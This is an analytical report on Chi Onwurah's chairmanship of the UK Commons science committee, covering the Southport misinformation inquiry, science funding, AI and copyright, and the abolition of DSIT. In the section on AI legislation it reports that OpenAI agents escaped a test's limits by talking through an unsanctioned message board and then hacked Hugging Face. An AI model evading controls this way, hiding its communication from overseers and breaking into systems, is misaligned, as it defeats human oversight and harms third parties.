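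Her distinction works only if the total goes up. If it stays flat and Horizon takes up to £1 billion, there is up to £1 billion less for everything else, which is the cut the universities feared. Her "we" also suggests that she identified with ministers, whom her committee was supposed to help judge on the budget. However, she had publicly warned a Labour chancellor against cutting research six days before a Budget.

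Kyle said the research budget had, in the end, risen by 8.5 per cent. In a post listed with *Black History is not just for October*, Onwurah welcomed the protection of core research funding and promised a "deep dive" with Freeman and the rest of the committee. The deep dive began on 12 November, with witnesses including the president of the Royal Society and the head of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Budget 2024* (2024).

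At the December hearing, though, the Conservative Kit Malthouse pressed hardest on the money. He pointed out that the same Budget had raised employers' national insurance, a payroll tax, so some of the 8.5 per cent increase would go back to the Treasury. He reckoned that the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory in London with 1,500 staff, would lose more than £2 million. When he asked Kyle in several ways how much of the increase would be lost this way, Kyle kept replying that he had not yet allocated the money, and Onwurah did not pursue the question.

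She was firmer about information. About £7 billion of public science spending lay outside DSIT, and the committee had written to ask Kyle for a report on it. He had agreed to look into this but had given no date, and when she asked for one, he said "in due course". She also got him to name three things that, six months later, the committee should hold him to account for: research that served national priorities, digital reform of government, and services that gave citizens more control. This fitted her campaign promise of accountability and delivery, although Kyle had chosen the tests himself and none had a numerical target.

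Onwurah, a long-serving Labour frontbencher, was able to question a Labour government, and she got ministers to make commitments on copyright and regional spending. But she mostly asked whether the government would deliver what it had promised, and rarely questioned whether the promises were good ones.

Research by Marc Geddes of the University of Edinburgh offers another way to look at her first months. Geddes and Holden Bates explain that he divides committee chairs into "catalysts", who work closely with their members and try to influence policy, and "chieftains", who set their own priorities and focus on the media and public debate. Neither type is necessarily tougher on ministers.

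At the hearings Onwurah behaved mostly like a catalyst. She let Freeman lead on growth, Gardner on AI and Josh Simons, a Labour member, on the digital centre. She told Times Higher Education that every member had experience in science or technology, which she did not think had happened before. She also offered Kyle a "constructive" relationship. Her ambition to change how the public sees science, set out in her magazine article, is more like a chieftain's, and the choice of first inquiry also fits that role. She had already named social media algorithms in her nomination statement, and Kyle thanked her in November for choosing the subject. But committees choose their inquiries in private, and two members, Simons and Emily Darlington, were clearly keen on the subject when it came up in December. The public record does not show whether Onwurah had to persuade anyone.

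## What became of the agenda, November 2024 to December 2026

### The misinformation inquiry

The committee's first inquiry under Onwurah grew out of the riots of summer 2024. On 29 July an attacker murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people were posting online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker named "Ali Al-Shakati". The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could publish about the real suspect, who was 17. Rioters then targeted mosques and migrants across the country. The committee asked how far social media companies had helped the false story to spread, and whether the Online Safety Act 2023, which put Ofcom in charge of regulating them, would have made any difference.

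It held four public hearings, received more than 80 written submissions and reported on 11 July 2025. The committee's report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, described how Channel3Now, a website posing as a news channel, had mixed the false name with genuine police statements. Within an hour, 270 accounts on X had mentioned the name, with nearly 3 million impressions. CheckMyAds, an investigative group, thought Google's advertising system had probably helped the site earn money from the story. Google said it had cut off the site's advertising income two days later, but did not tell the committee how much it or the site had made.

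The committee blamed the companies' business model. Advertising brings in about 98 per cent of Meta's revenue, and people who stay longer on a platform see more adverts, so the algorithms favour posts likely to hold attention, whether or not they are true. The companies replied that harmful posts lose them money by driving advertisers away, and Ofcom thought the argument had some merit. The MPs sided with the critics, but they had little direct evidence of what the algorithms had done, because the companies keep the details secret. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025), when Onwurah presented the report on 17 July, she told the Commons that the committee had noticed a "lack of real evidence" on how misinformation spreads. The committee's claim that amplified posts helped drive the riots is plausible, but nobody had measured how much the posts increased the number of rioters.

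The committee set out five principles for regulation: public safety, free expression, responsibility, users' control over their data and feeds, and transparency. It wanted the government to make platforms demote posts that fact-checkers had found false. Platforms would also have to assess and report the risks from legal but harmful content. Users would be able to reset the data that algorithms use to choose posts for them. A new body, not funded by the industry, would regulate the process of digital advertising, or Ofcom would get extra powers to do so.

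Two of the committee's principles are hard to reconcile. It said that neither the government nor companies should be "arbiters of truth", but it also wanted platforms to demote false posts, which requires someone to decide which posts are false. The committee left that decision to fact-checkers, although Onwurah told MPs that Meta was replacing fact-checking in some countries with community notes, as X had done.

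The committee found little evidence that the Online Safety Act would have helped even if every part had been in force. It was unclear how far the Act applied to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). A chatbot came under the Act if it let users share material with each other, searched more than one website or produced pornography. Ofcom called the legal position on chatbots "not entirely clear", but a minister, Baroness Jones, told the committee that the Act "does cover generative AI".

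The MPs wanted to settle this with a law requiring AI companies to send Ofcom assessments of the risks from different prompts and outputs, explain their safeguards, and keep harmful material from children. Companies would also have to label their systems' output with watermarks that nobody could remove. The proposed law dealt with misinformation and harmful content, whereas Labour's promised AI bill was meant to address the dangers of frontier AI.

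The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's and Ofcom's replies on 17 October 2025. The government refused to legislate on generative AI platforms, saying that the Act already covered them, and promised only to keep advertising "under review", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). Ofcom and the government also resisted new duties on small but risky platforms, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). The committee later said that ministers had accepted almost all of its conclusions but rejected almost all of its recommendations, while Lewis Silkin described the refusals more mildly as "several".

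Ministers had some reason to wait. Powers under the Act were still coming into force during 2025, and in March of that year Peter Kyle, then science secretary, had told Onwurah he would act if they proved too weak. But much of the content that worried the committee was legal. Onwurah said the government "seems complacent", and that it was only a matter of time before there were more riots like those of 2024, as PoliticsHome's *More Southport style attacks without action on misinformation warns committee* reported.

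She tried again in spring 2026, after the committee took evidence on whether to restrict social media for under-16s. She wrote to Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking the government to reconsider the 2025 recommendations and legislate in the new session of Parliament. She said that any other consumer product that did such harm "would've been recalled or changed", according to Digital Watch's *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections*. Her committee asked for better enforcement of existing age limits, while the Education Committee wanted a statutory ban on social media for children.

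The committee also followed up the report with an inquiry, "Neuroscience and digital childhoods". Onwurah had told the Commons in July 2025 that the committee was considering an inquiry into young people's cognitive development, and UK Parliament listed a session for 10 June 2026. Ministers had by then asked Ofcom to speed up changes to its codes of practice, according to a written answer from Narayan reported in Westminster Brief's *Ofcom crisis response protocol*.

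### Growth, neglected areas and suggestions from the public

Growth had been the vaguest of Onwurah's priorities, but the committee spent a good deal of time on it. *Flying blind: innovation, growth and the regions*, a committee report, took up the regional funding question she had put to Kyle in her first weeks. The committee also opened inquiries into investment in the life sciences and, in February 2025, into DSIT's new role as the digital centre of government.

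In July 2026 the committee published a report on science diplomacy, the use of research and innovation to support foreign policy, growth and national security. Onwurah told the Commons that Britain was good at research but less good at turning it into large companies, according to UK Parliament. A government fund to attract foreign researchers had announced only 18 arrivals by June. The committee recommended specialist investment funds for technology that takes years to pay off, and said the government should buy more from young British firms. Onwurah said a signed government contract was worth more to such a company than anything else.

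Onwurah was harder on ministers over international scientific agreements than she had been in her first months as chair. The committee called the government's approach "opportunistic" and said the government had no coherent strategy. The committee had little time to press DSIT on this, because Burnham abolished the department the same month.

The committee did less on the neglected areas. Her example from the biological sciences got some attention through the life sciences inquiry, and health was one of three subjects the committee examined in its science diplomacy work. But her other two examples, diversity in STEM and research reproducibility, do not appear to have had their own inquiries by December 2026. In its science diplomacy report, the committee asked for a plan to train more people in critical technologies, but that is a different question from which groups are missing from science.

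Onwurah kept her promise to let other people help choose the committee's subjects. In December 2024 the committee launched Under the Microscope, a call for ideas from schools, businesses, expert groups, under-represented communities and others. The committee received more than 300 responses, from places as far apart as Orkney and London, and published them in October 2026. Common themes were AI, health systems and STEM skills, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026).

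The committee says that the responses shaped its work on online harms and health innovation. This is its own assessment of the exercise, and it had been considering the childhood inquiry since at least July 2025, when it was still hearing calls from other MPs for action on the same subject. The link is clearer for low-energy computing, which aims to reduce the electricity computers use. The committee invited several researchers from among the respondents to pitch their work, and opened an inquiry into the subject as a result. The exercise therefore gave the committee at least one subject that Onwurah had not named in 2024, although the 300 respondents chose to write in and were not a representative sample of the public.

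### Her position on AI law

Onwurah did not take up the AI bill in her first months as chair. Early in 2025, press reports said that ministers would not publish it before the summer, to please the Trump administration. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked European attempts to regulate the industry. Onwurah then urged the government to bring the bill forward. As then described, it would have required companies to give their large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to British regulators for testing. The bill was partly a response to fears that AI could threaten humanity.

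On 7 May 2025 she spoke on a bill about the use of data, which had become the main focus of the dispute over AI and copyright. The previous December she had welcomed the idea of making developers build an opt-out for artists and writers, but she now said the government's proposals "give all the power to the tech platforms". She argued that companies had no reason to build an opt-out if they could use the work whenever none existed. She wanted the minister to convince them that he would impose a system if they did not produce one, and she suggested a competition with a government contract as the prize.

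Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records Onwurah saying that the opposite of regulation is "bad regulation", not an absence of regulation. She was talking about copyright, but the remark also reflects her wider view. She had worked for a regulator, and she did not think that leaving an industry alone would prevent regulation permanently.

She supported the data bill overall. Apart from copyright, her main worry was a clause that let researchers reuse personal data without consent, which she feared technology companies would use to train AI models. With help from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, she drafted two amendments to narrow it. One would have put a basic definition of scientific research into the law. She asked whether Chelsea, a football club reported to have claimed research tax credits, could collect data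 on visiting Newcastle fans and reuse it as research.

A month later she signed a joint letter with Meg Hillier, chair of the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs, and Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee. They objected to how Kyle had set up a parliamentary working group on copyright, rather than to the copyright policy itself. The government had emailed invitations to general committee inboxes on a Friday evening and spoken in a broadcast the next morning as if the committees had accepted, according to Beyond the Vote's *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee* (2025). Nobody had explained who could join or what the group would produce. The chairs also feared that people would confuse the group with the science and culture committees' own joint work on AI and copyright.

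Onwurah was much warmer towards the government in her New Statesman article that June, *Defining our optimal role in the global AI ecosystem* (Onwurah, 2025). She praised the AI action plan and said Britain had to "go hard and fast" to catch up with competitors in using AI. She argued for open-source AI because outsiders can inspect it and small firms can build on it, which was close to what the Royal Statistical Society had asked of her in 2024. She wanted Britain to be known for "ethical and responsible deployment", but did not call for an AI bill.

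One of her examples was a London council that uses sensors to follow older residents' daily routines, so that help can come quickly if someone does not get up. Nine months earlier she had told the Commons that many of her constituents felt watched. She did not say in the article whether the residents had agreed to the sensors or who could see the data.

By 2026 Onwurah was talking more about dependence on other countries. In a debate on 10 March, Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member of her committee, suggested that technology is sovereign if a foreign power cannot switch it off, and she called this a very important point, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In July she told MPs that the United States had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models. She said this proved that "there is actually a kill switch". She asked the government to define technological sovereignty,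 particularly for AI, and to find out where British supply chains depended on others.

A British law on testing would not solve this problem, because it cannot make an American company or the American government keep a model available. The committee's answer was investment and government buying. Kendall had told the committee the day before that she wanted Britain to have its own capability in frontier models, chips and computing power.

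### The end of DSIT

The committee usually held DSIT to account through hearings like the one on 8 July 2026, when Kendall and her most senior official took 105 questions, according to the committee's transcript. Later that month Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. The government divided DSIT's work between the Cabinet Office, the new BIST and an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

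Onwurah complained that ministers would not say who was doing what. On 4 August, Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that the committee had asked for details of the plans for science as soon as possible. Two days later, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026), she said the press had reported where DSIT's teams would go but that this "remains unconfirmed".

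The committee held a hearing on the abolition on 15 September. The committee's notice, *Machinery of government changes* (2026), explains how the government split up the work but gives no reason for the decision. All six witnesses came from outside government, including Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, Royal Society president Paul Nurse, and Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. They could discuss the likely effects on AI policy and research funding, but no minister was there to defend the decision.

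The day before, the Commons was due to rename the committee the Science and Technology Committee and limit its formal remit to the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee would become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and examine BIST. This would restore the arrangement from before DSIT's creation in 2023, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Burnham had also abolished the cabinet committee on digital and technology, so for the moment no group of senior ministers had a specific brief for science.

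This was a great loss for Onwurah. In 2024 she had written with some pride that the committee covered data, digital and AI policy. Now she no longer had a department whose ministers and budget she could examine. The loss was not total, though. Clark's committee had begun its AI inquiry before DSIT existed, so a science committee with this narrow formal remit had worked on AI before. In 2026, however, another Commons committee had a stronger claim to the subject, and its chair wanted it.

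### Two committees and no AI bill

On 4 September, after DSIT had gone but before the change of remit, Onwurah wrote to Narayan, whom Burnham had made minister for AI with the right to attend cabinet. In July several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They had then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked:

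- what the government thought the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework;
- what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether they were adequate;
- what ministers had discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing controls, and how confident they were in the companies' testing before release;
- whether voluntary commitments were still enough, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

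These questions were much closer to the concerns behind the AI bill than anything she had asked Kyle in her first months. In November 2024 she had steered a discussion of frontier AI safety towards the harm AI was already doing. By September 2026 a frontier developer's own systems had broken into another company, so she could ask about present harm and future risk together.

The letter also concerned Matt Clifford, who had written the AI action plan Onwurah defended in January 2025. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what checks the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how the government would protect commercially valuable information.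 She requested a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

Other parliamentarians were pressing for action too. Onwurah had attended a hearing in February at which the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, questioned Narayan about AI regulation. On 14 September the committee reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated AI regulation. It also thought developers had too much freedom to pass legal responsibility to the organisations using their systems.

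Byrne's committee held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the MPs put this evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, also appeared, alongside senior officials. Byrne said the officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This largely answered Onwurah's question about new legal requirements, though the officials had been speaking to a different committee.

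Byrne planned a long inquiry with a series of short reports, timed to influence particular decisions. In November his committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which called for legislation and a regulator. The main parliamentary case for an AI law now came from the committee that examined BIST, though Onwurah had asked for the bill more than a year earlier.

In early December, Burnham's office said it agreed with America's National Security Agency that recent advances by AI companies could seriously threaten the encryption that keeps internet traffic private, though the danger was neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reported that "the chair of the technology committee" called for urgent regulation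 in response on 4 December. This probably means Onwurah, since her committee has technology in its name and Byrne's does not. American officials and the companies were recommending a switch to newer encryption methods. Regulating AI developers would not replace that switch, but it could affect how they test and release models that find weaknesses in encryption.

The government still had no AI bill before Parliament. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham has since indicated that he wants international principles before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He has no date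 for the bill, which Labour promised in 2024.
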